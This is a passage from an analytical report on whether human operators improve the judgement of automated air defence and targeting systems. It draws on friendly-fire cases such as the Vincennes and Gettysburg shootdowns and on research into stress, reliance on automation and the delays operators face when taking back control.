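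If attackers and friendly aircraft are equally common, waiting reduces harm only when a wrong engagement is at least twice as bad as a missed threat. If nine in ten tracks are attackers, a wrong engagement has to be about 18 times as bad. If only one in ten is an attacker, waiting is worthwhile even if a wrong engagement is only a quarter as bad as a missed threat. A standing order to "take a few more seconds" would therefore help near a busy air route and do harm in a mass raid.

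Attacking the wrong target can also slow later decisions. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a study of friend-or-foe identification for the US Congress, reproduces an Army list of the effects of killing one's own side. The list includes hesitation, closer supervision of units and loss of initiative.

### Independent and shared information

In the model above, every look adds new information. But if a sensor has a constant fault, every look repeats the same error, and an operator who studies the display longer becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. The operator can correct for the fault only with information that did not come from that sensor.

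Faulty IFF is a good example, because a missing reply can come from an enemy or from broken equipment. Suppose half of the unidentified tracks near a ship are hostile, and hostile aircraft never give a valid reply. If friendly aircraft fail to reply 2% of the time, a silent track is 98% likely to be hostile. If a fault loses 40% of friendly replies, the probability drops to 71%. The screen may look the same in both cases, so the operator needs to know that the IFF equipment is failing. A technician or the previous shift may know this even if the software has not detected the fault.

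Data link delays can also make one aircraft appear as two. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second moves 2 km in eight seconds. If its position report arrives eight seconds late, the software may fail to match the report with the radar return, and the operator sees a friendly aircraft in one place and an unknown one 2 km away. Jamming can shorten a radar's detection range. If it cut the range in the worked case from 24 to 16.5 km, the crew would have 25 seconds instead of 50. Jammed or broken radios also cut the operator off from people with other information when the radar picture is least reliable.

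A crew can use a flight schedule to know to expect an airliner or a returning jet, but the schedule cannot prove that a particular track is that aircraft. A pilot or lookout who sees the aircraft can identify it directly, but this is rarely possible at night or from 24 km away. Another ship or a radar aircraft provides an independent check only if it uses its own sensors rather than repeating a track it received over the network.

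All of these take time to use. A crew with 20 seconds to decide can perhaps ask one short question by radio, if the radio works. Schedules, known faults and the positions of friendly aircraft therefore have to reach the operator before the attack begins.

### The *Gettysburg*

The US Navy's investigation of the cruiser *Gettysburg* gives the fullest public account of how such failures combine. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had just attacked the group with drones and anti-ship missiles. The cruiser then fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. One destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet, according to the defence news site TWZ's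 article *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

The *Gettysburg*'s crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Air Force Times (2025) reports that the ship's system showed the jets as "unknown", and TWZ reports that the crew mistook the first one for a Houthi anti-ship missile. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks, sometimes displaying outdated replies. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift, which did not know about the IFF fault, took over while the jets were returning.

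The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead could have given the ship an independent view, but it had trouble with its own radar. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, and it took no part in planning that day's strikes.

Fortune (2024) notes that earlier Houthi attacks had left sailors "just seconds" to decide, but neither TWZ nor Air Force Times says how long passed between the jets' reappearance on radar and the first launch. The time available to correct the mistake is clearer. Both launches happened between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and the carrier group received its first sign of trouble at 11:25. The battle watch captain, who monitors the fight for the group's commander,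 gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. By then, an order could not have saved either jet. The crew had also targeted a third jet but had not fired at it.

Aegis tracked the aircraft and combined the IFF and network data, but the investigators attributed the decision to fire to the ship's captain. They judged it wrong given "the totality of information available" and, according to the military news site Task & Purpose, "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that the captain had low situation awareness (a poor grasp of what was present and what it would do next) and that the team could not help restore it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Software faults also contributed. A Navy officer told reporters that the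 IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

Some of the missing information may have existed on the ship. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, relied on unnamed sources for *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which Station HYPO published months before the official report. Eyer writes that one operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. He says another recognised the jet's radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. In his account, someone on the carrier also said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act. The published findings on faulty IFF and weak backup are consistent with this account but do not confirm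 its details.

As the first premise predicts, the captain, who had the authority to fire, lacked decisive information. Other people in the carrier group knew that the jets were coming in to land, but this information did not reach the captain in time. An autonomous weapon connected to the same faulty IFF and network would have lacked it too, so the investigation is not evidence that Aegis would have done better alone.

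### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Much less is known about two shootdowns during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American command for the region, attributes the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

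That wording suggests a missile battery on the ground, but later reports point to a pilot. According to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, three people familiar with initial reports told the *Wall Street Journal* that one Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered the airspace. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* repeats a similar account from *Air & Space Forces Magazine*. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that in June, Iranian pilots said on state television that their raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. CENTCOM mentioned Iranian aircraft, so this is possible, but the pilots had an obvious reason to claim the credit.

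None of these reports establishes what the Kuwaiti pilot saw, how long the decision took or whether the F-15Es' IFF was working. It was daylight, so the pilot may have been able to identify the jets by sight, depending on the firing distance. No source attributes the error to automation. If a pilot did choose the targets, the incident is evidence about identifying aircraft in a crowded sky and has little to do with supervising an autonomous weapon.

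The second loss happened near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The pilot ejected and survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports a preliminary American finding of "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced on the same day that it would use this term in place of "friendly fire", so the term does not describe a cause. An unnamed American official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet.

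CENTCOM said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile attacks on commercial shipping and American forces. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). CENTCOM has not said what the other crew saw, how much time they had or how automated their equipment was. Until it reports the results of its full investigation, which is still under way, the case cannot support or weaken the premise.

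### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down an airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iran's accident investigators, the crew of a Tor, a mobile short-range missile system, had moved it without realigning its direction reference. Every bearing on its display was therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees, and the airliner appeared to come from a direction where the operator did not expect civilian traffic. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the command centre, and the operator fired without the required approval.

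The first missile struck less than three minutes after take-off. A senior commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which operated the launcher, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The Guard had an interest in showing that there was no time, and the operator could still have held fire.

The Tor's computer calculated the target's position from the wrong reference, but by Iran's account the operator was responsible for both identifying the target and launching the missile. Another minute at the display would have given him the same wrong bearing. The airliner was on a scheduled route and civilian controllers knew where it was, so a working line to someone with the airport's departure list could have exposed the error. Bode and Watts include the shootdown in their studies of how people and machines interact in air defence.

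Canada, which lost many citizens and residents in the attack, set up a forensic team that found no evidence of a premeditated order. The team had no access to the launcher, the crash site or the operator, and considered Iran's explanation incomplete. It is still unclear why the alignment error went unnoticed and exactly how communications failed. Iran also made a wrong engagement more likely by leaving civilian airspace open while expecting an attack, and no one at the launcher could change that decision.

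All four cases ended in a wrong engagement, so they cannot show how often crews under similar pressure correctly identify a friendly aircraft and hold fire. They do show that decisive information can be nearby and still not reach the person who needs it. Any argument for keeping an operator is therefore weaker if it relies on what other people in the organisation know. Better communications could also make the same operator more useful, even with no more time to decide.

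### Review time per proposed target

When software proposes targets for planned strikes, the time to review each building or person depends on how many targets commanders want reviewed and how many reviewers they assign, not on a physical deadline like that set by an approaching missile. Ten analysts working eight hours each can spend 48 minutes on each of 100 targets. If the software proposes 5,000 and commanders want all of them checked the same day, the analysts have about 58 seconds for each.

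The best-known allegation of such hurried reviews concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the magazine, they did this despite knowing that the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

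The Israeli military disputed this, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous officers describing their own practice, and no outside body has published records of review times that would confirm or refute it.

If the officers' description is right, the check could have corrected only a narrow range of errors. Confirming that a target is a man reveals a mistake if the software has selected a woman, but not if it has selected the wrong man. The check would block few correct proposals, so it would not make the software's decisions much worse. The harm would come from people treating the approval as evidence that someone had examined the intelligence, and approving more strikes as a result.

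Witnesses at a US congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 raised a broader version of this concern. They warned that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They argued that people have less time to intervene as AI does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets. Their warning also covered software that only makes recommendations.

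Faster software does not have to shorten the review. If it prepares a target file in one hour instead of ten, commanders can give the saved time to the reviewer or use it to approve more targets. For a planned strike, they can also refuse to approve any target that nobody has had time to check against a separate source, but the captain of a ship with a missile 10 km away does not have that option.

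## What stress does to the operator's judgement

The argument's second premise, that stress lowers a crew's discrimination, is hard to test because stress usually occurs alongside workload, time pressure or fatigue. *Cognitive Performance Under Stress* (Yates, Klatzky and Young, 1995) defines stress as a person's reaction to an apparent serious threat to their welfare, which arises when they doubt they can meet the demands on them. Workload is the amount of mental work a task requires at one time. Time pressure is a shortage of time for that work, and fatigue is the decline that follows long effort or lost sleep.

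Fear, fatigue, time pressure and heavy workload can occur separately, but they tend to occur together in combat, and experiments on one often serve as evidence about another. Burke (2007), in *Friend/foe Identification Accuracy And Shooting Performance*, had people pick out enemy targets in a rifle simulator while they also did a memory task. Workload rose with the demands of the tasks, and shooting performance fell. This is a good reason to give an operator fewer jobs, but it is weak evidence about the effects of fear. The remedies also differ, since earlier detection relieves time pressure and rest relieves fatigue, but a rested crew with plenty of time may still be frightened.

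### How stress may change judgement

One mechanism researchers have proposed is narrowed attention. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued in 1959 that people use fewer cues as they become more aroused. They drop irrelevant cues before relevant ones, so mild stress can improve performance and severe stress can ruin it. A crew member fixed on how fast an aircraft is closing may stop looking at whether it is climbing.

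Stress also seems to reduce working memory, the capacity to briefly hold and combine information. An operator needs it to compare an aircraft's current height with its height half a minute ago. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) pooled 51 studies of acute stress and found that it impaired working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and the ability to switch between ways of thinking by about 0.3. These effects are small and come mostly from laboratory stressors.

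Under stress, people may also fall back on habit. Schwabe and Wolf (2009) taught people to obtain two foods by two different actions, then let them eat one food until they no longer wanted it. Stressed people kept choosing the action that produced the unwanted food, while unstressed people switched. Falling back on a practised drill helps a weapons crew if the drill fits the situation, but is dangerous otherwise.

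The remaining mechanism is "scenario fulfillment", the term investigators of the *Vincennes* shootdown used for fitting new data to an expected story. Someone who believes an attack is under way reads ambiguous data as part of it and discounts data that do not fit. Calm people do this too, but stress could make it worse because testing a belief against an alternative takes attention and memory, which stress reduces.

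Narrowed attention and weaker memory make the operator worse at telling real attacks from false alarms, because the operator uses less of the available evidence. Expecting an attack may instead change the operator's decision threshold, so that they fire on weak signs of an attack and stop only when the evidence against one is overwhelming.

### Experiments on service members and police

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) tested 36 police officers on a decision similar to a weapon operator's. Suspects appeared suddenly on a screen and either fired a gun or surrendered, and the officers had to decide whether to shoot. To make the officers anxious, one condition used a device that could fire small plastic bullets back at them. Anxious officers shot more often at suspects who were surrendering. Their gaze did not change, so the researchers concluded that anxiety had made them act more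 on the threat they expected than on what they saw. The researchers describe the result as a bias towards shooting, which means that the officers needed less evidence of a threat before they fired, rather than that they became worse at telling the two kinds of suspect apart.

*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (McGuire and Bernkopf, 2023) describes an experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School that separated stress from time pressure. The 80 participants, 75 of them on active duty, predicted the next number in a sequence, saw the answer of one of two AI partners and then made a final choice. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but participants were told that both were right about 90% of the time. Beforehand, half the participants took a standard stress test that makes people perform under critical observation. It raised their anxiety scores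 and levels of cortisol, a stress hormone.

The researchers had predicted that stress would make people rely more on the AI, but they found no overall effect. Both stressed and unstressed participants followed the better partner more often than the worse one. Stress reduced reliance on the better partner only among men who did not know that they would earn 40 cents for each right answer. Stressed men who knew about the money relied on the better partner 27 percentage points more than on the worse one, compared with 10 points for stressed men who did not know. The subgroups were small, and the pandemic had kept the whole sample below its planned size, so the finding needs further testing. If it holds, sailors defending their own ship may cope well with stress, as the men motivated by the money did.

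In 1995, Yates and colleagues doubted that results like these carry over to combat, because ethics rules keep laboratory threats mild, consent forms remove surprise, and the sessions are short. They considered it impossible to say whether the findings held under extreme stress.

One study suggests that much harsher stress can have large effects. Morgan and colleagues (2004) studied 509 American service members in mock captivity at a survival school. Each went through a gentle interrogation and a physically violent one. In a later live line-up, about 62% correctly identified the gentle interrogator and about 30% the violent one. The task tested memory for a face, not a decision to fire, and the captivity also involved hunger and lost sleep. Still, a difference this large is a reason not to treat the small effects found in laboratories as the maximum.

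These experiments support the claim that stress can cause wrong engagements better than they support the second premise as stated. None measured whether a weapons crew under fire becomes worse at telling targets from non-targets.

### Time pressure and reliance on the machine

Time pressure may also change how closely an operator follows the machine, though experiments on this conflict. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people detect targets in a drone simulation with an automated aid. People who had to hurry depended on the aid more, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

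Time pressure can improve results by discouraging people from overriding an accurate aid. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, a follow-up with 72 students, used an aid that was right 95% of the time. Few people can spot such an aid's errors reliably enough to improve on it by overriding it. Later work on the same effect suggests that time pressure helps only when targets are hard to find.

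In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, with a highly reliable automated aid, a less reliable one or none. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid's advice protected people from the effects of haste when it came after they had made their own assessment, but not when it came before they had looked at the X-ray.

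Two other experiments fall between these results. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had people accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicles to send on missions. They caught fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate about 7% of the time. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it led the experts to give the advice more weight and made the resulting errors larger. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes earlier findings as mixed, citing Rieger and Manzey as evidence of reduced reliance, and suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task.

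Differences in study design could explain much of the conflict. Operators have reason to follow the aid when they don't have time to check it, as when a target is hard to find. When they can form an impression at a glance, they may skip the advice to save time. The studies also report different measures, and operators can follow an aid more often without the two performing better together. No single experiment has varied the aid's reliability, the order of advice and the difficulty of checking, so this explanation remains untested.

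If an operator has a veto over a weapon, relying more on the machine brings the results closer to those of the machine alone. Under this report's premise, the results would be worse than that, because the operator keeps intervening after their judgement has deteriorated.

### Iran Air Flight 655

In the most studied case, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Fogarty (1988) could compare the crew's testimony with second-by-second recordings from the ship's Aegis system.

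The *Vincennes* opened fire on Iranian gunboats at about 06:43 UTC. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. The distances and heights in the table come from the ship's recordings.

| Time (UTC) | Distance | Height | What happened |
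|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | 270 m | Aegis detects the aircraft and numbers it track 4474. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 06:48 | 81 km | 760 m | The frigate *Sides* reports the same aircraft as track 4131, and the *Vincennes*'s system adopts that number. |
| 06:49 | 74 km | 1,220 m | The crew begins radio warnings. |
| 06:50 | 63 km | 1,880 m | An operator reports an IFF code that Iranian F-14s use. The ship tells headquarters that an F-14 is approaching. |
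| 06:51 | 54 km | 2,130 m | The ship announces that it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away. Headquarters agrees but wants a warning first. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and the captain raises a hand in acknowledgement. |
| 06:52 | 37 km | 3,050 m | The captain holds fire. |
| 06:53 | 30 km | 3,420 m | Late in this minute, a petty officer starts reporting that the aircraft is descending. |
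| 06:54 | 22 km | 3,770 m | The captain turns the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, at 4,110 m. |

Captain Will Rogers made the decision about seven minutes after detection, but he had known of a possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds. For much of that time he was directing the fight with the gunboats. A forward gun jammed, and he ordered a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the rear gun. The ship heeled over, equipment fell in the command centre and the lights on the large displays flickered.

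The operator probably reported an F-14 because the IFF interrogator did not follow the selected aircraft. The operator had pointed it at the airport and selected the airliner's track, but it kept interrogating the area around the runway for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply that led to the report could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never attached the code in that reply to Flight 655.

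The crew also took the pilots' silence as a hostile sign. Five of the ship's nine warnings went out on a military distress frequency, although the regional command's briefing said that commercial aircraft would not answer on it. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian distress frequency. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator who had checked the airline timetable concluded that no flight was due, partly because of the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

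### A climb reported as a descent

The airliner climbed throughout, but in the last 20 to 30 seconds the captain heard a petty officer report that it was descending and speeding up. Three other crew members backed the report, although they may have got the idea from him.

One explanation is that the airliner's track number had changed. At 06:51 a British ship's data link reused its old number, 4474, for a friendly aircraft well over 150 km away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Rogers asked about the old number and received the other aircraft's data. Fogarty found that no crossover of track numbers had occurred on the data link, which rules out a computer mix-up, but a person could still have asked about the wrong number. The recordings show that one console on the *Vincennes* did call up the other aircraft for five seconds. It was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445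 knots that one operator remembered for the airliner, whose real speed was about 380. The match is suggestive but does not show what the captain heard.

Fogarty considered two simpler possibilities. The petty officer might have called out only the falling range, which listeners took for height, or he might have misread one figure as the other. People's memories were also confused. One supervisor recalled an aircraft at 7,800 feet (2,380 m), which matched the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

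A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, brought in after the formal hearings closed, suggested that stress and fixation had led the petty officer to unconsciously distort the data to fit an attack. General George Crist, the regional commander, accepted this as the most reasonable explanation. He pointed out that the ship's senior air-warfare adviser could have caught the error by glancing at his own console. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he had worked with and trusted.

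The recordings contain less ambiguous signs of strain. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar to guide the missile before anyone had authorised it. The officer who had to authorise it was repeatedly prompted to select a weapon but pressed other buttons. But that officer was inexperienced in the post, so poor training could account for some of these mistakes. The mistakes also delayed the launch and played no part in identifying the aircraft.

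### What Aegis knew, and what *Sides* did with it

Aegis had not identified the aircraft as civilian, though some accounts of the shootdown say it had. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type and that people still had to judge this. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

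Aegis accurately recorded data consistent with an airliner, including a steady climb inside a civilian air corridor and a transponder code of a kind that both civilian and military aircraft use. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists where the first official account departed from those data, including Crowe's initial statement that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor.

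Aegis might still have shot down the airliner if the crew had left it to fire by itself. A standing order applied the "assumed enemy" label to every track that originated in Iran. Under a preset rule to engage approaching tracks with that label, the weapon could have engaged the airliner without stress playing any part.

The frigate *Sides*, about 33 km to the east, shared data with the *Vincennes* and had its own radar on the airliner. Its captain, David Carlson, saw the aircraft at about 11,000 feet (3,350 m), judged it no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. He reasoned that its course would not bring it close to *Sides*, it emitted no fighter radar, F-14s had little ability to attack ships and earlier flights had behaved similarly. The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that he took it for an airliner, but Fogarty records only "non-threat". Some of his crew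 had recognised it as a regular civilian flight and said they had reported this, but the officer who should have received the report did not remember it.

*Sides* is an imperfect comparison for testing the effect of stress, because its crew was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it. The comparison still shows that an officer with much the same data could reach the right judgement in the same few minutes.

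### Stress, displays or orders

Poor design is enough to explain some of the errors, even without stress. The large screens that the captain and his advisers used could not show an aircraft's altitude, so they had to read it from small consoles or ask someone. The IFF control stayed pointed at the runway unless the operator moved it by hand. Fogarty recommended changes to both, and Crowe also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

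Rogers's orders explain why he could launch despite so much doubt. After the attack on the *Stark*, the Navy had told captains they need not wait to be shot at. The rules required them to positively identify an aircraft before engaging it, unless it showed hostile intent. Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft on that course much as he would an F-14. If so, a calm captain might also have fired. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

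Carlson blamed the ship's conduct more than its circumstances. *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes him as saying that other officers called the ship "Robo Cruiser". The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* describes an earlier confrontation with an Iranian warship in which headquarters ordered the cruiser to back off. In his book, Rogers portrayed himself as cautious in that encounter. On 3 July he let the aircraft pass the 37 km point at which he had permission to fire, because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

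Stress is therefore the leading explanation only for the false reports that the airliner was descending, and investigators disagreed about how much those reports mattered. Crowe thought they were unlikely to have settled the decision, in which case better displays and different orders would have done more to save the airliner than a calmer crew. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, which would mean that stress removed the best remaining chance to stop the launch.

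### Experts who decide well under pressure

Many experienced people make good decisions in seconds. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders in the 1980s about difficult incidents and found that they rarely compared options. In about four out of five decisions, the commanders recognised a familiar type of situation, thought of a response that usually worked and, if there was time, imagined how it would play out. This process, called recognition-primed decision making, needs little working memory, so stress should damage it less than step-by-step analysis.

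In a cleaner test of time pressure, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared chess masters with weaker players in normal games and in fast games that allowed about six seconds a move. Playing fast lowered the quality of the masters' moves much less than that of the weaker players' moves. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996) studied 14 incidents involving Aegis crews and found that officers also relied mainly on recognizing the situation. They spent most of their effort understanding what was happening and rarely compared courses of action.

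Operators who rely on recognising familiar situations make mistakes when a new situation only resembles an old one. The *Vincennes* crew knew that Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle at sea in April 1988, and on 3 July an aircraft took off from the same runway during another battle. Investigators blamed stress for the crew interpreting events to fit the story they expected, but that story also came from a pattern the crew recognised.

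Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only when the environment contains regular cues and the expert has had long practice with prompt feedback. Fire commanders see many fires and soon learn whether they were right, but air defence crews see very few real attackers. The *Vincennes* crew trained in May 1988 against 17 attacking aircraft with ordinary air traffic nearby, but in that exercise they told friend from enemy mainly by coded military IFF replies, which an airliner cannot give. The ship also missed two exercises designed for the region because it was deployed in a hurry. Fogarty recommended that future missile exercises include drones flying like airliners, close to simulated attackers.

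### What the Navy's research programme achieved

In 1990 the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) in response to the shootdown. The programme produced a prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. It plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, so officers could see when an aircraft was climbing. Another panel listed the evidence for and against each interpretation of a track, which made it harder to ignore data that did not fit what officers expected. In simulations, experienced officers using the prototype were more aware of the critical aircraft and spent less time asking each other for basic facts.

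In other TADMUS research, Entin and Serfaty (1999) trained naval teams to notice signs of stress in one another and to pass on important information before being asked. These teams outperformed untrained ones in simulated air defence, including under high stress.

In stress-exposure training, which the programme helped to develop, trainees learn how stress is likely to affect them, practise coping skills, and then do their real task under gradually increasing pressure. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) reviewed 37 studies of a closely related method, stress inoculation training, and found that it correlated at about 0.5 with lower performance anxiety and 0.3 with better performance. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) found that the benefits of stress training carried over to a new stressor and a new task. The stress studied in both papers was far milder than that of combat.

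Training and displays can therefore reduce the weakness described in the second premise, although no test has shown by how much in a real attack. A ship also has to keep up the training, and the *Gettysburg*'s teamwork failures came more than three decades after TADMUS began.

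## Taking control back after long monitoring

An operator may supervise an automated weapon for weeks before it makes a mistake. The argument's third premise is that so much monitoring leaves the operator unready to correct it. In 2004, a year after Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly jets, the general in charge of the US Army's air defence centre described the job in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email led to an investigation by Hawley, who came to think that nobody should expect people to supervise such a system reliably.

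Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have been watching a process instead of running it intervene more slowly and less well.

### How operators lose readiness

Attention declines first. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because radar operators on long air patrols were missing submarines. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step per second, and had to report occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. The figure then rose only slightly, to 28% in the last half-hour.

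This vigilance decline is partly a change in the decision threshold. People who rarely see a signal stop expecting one and need more evidence before they report it. In a meta-analysis of 42 studies, See et al. (1995) found that people can also get worse at telling signals from non-signals, by an amount that depends on the task.

An alarm removes much of the problem because a bored operator no longer has to find the target. Patriot's display draws attention to threatening tracks, but it gives no alarm when the software has misclassified a friendly jet as a missile, which is the error the operator is there to catch.

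Situation awareness declines next. Identifying tracks by hand requires an operator to remember where each one came from and predict where it will go, but an operator who only watches can let this knowledge go out of date without any immediate consequence.

Skill fades more slowly, and some kinds fade more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their instrument scanning and control handling had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. An air defence operator's job is mostly this second kind of work.

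When the software does go wrong, the operator has to notice, work out what it has been doing, decide whether to intervene and remember how. In the earlier cruise missile example, the operator had 20 seconds to decide. An operator who spends 15 of them working out what is happening has five left to judge whether the track is hostile.

### Bainbridge's argument and later tests

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people do it badly, then leave people the parts that nobody could automate, including rescuing the system when it fails. The operator therefore gets less practice but has to handle harder cases. Bainbridge noted that plant operators who controlled the process manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what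 it was doing, but an operator who has to take over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could check a computer's decisions at all if the computer decided faster and used more information than a person could. The paper's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never practise on a real failure.

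Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made route decisions in a car navigation task under one of five arrangements: they worked by hand, the software advised them, the software acted only with their consent, the software acted unless they vetoed it, or the software did everything. Then the software failed and everyone had to decide alone.

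People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after it failed than those who had worked by hand. They perceived the basic facts about as well but understood them less well. The loss was smaller when people kept a part in the decisions, and Endsley and Kiris thought its most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. A weapons operator with the same problem could read out a track's speed and height correctly and still be slow to see what they meant.

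*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance but worsened situation awareness and performance after the automation failed. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Patriot crosses that boundary even in semi-automatic mode, because its software ranks the targets.

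These experiments mostly used simplified tasks and participants with little experience with them. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. The out-of-the-loop problem is well established in the laboratory, but how large it is in expert crews is uncertain.

### Drivers and pilots who have to take over

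Automated cars provide the most measurements of how long people take to resume control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. But the 26 drivers whom Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked to take over with no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

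Drivers taking over from automation can put their hands on the wheel quickly, but Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that they needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those given five seconds decided sooner but generally responded worse.

Understanding a scene also takes time. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the final positions and relative speeds of the cars. Accuracy about positions stopped improving once the videos lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but accuracy about speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

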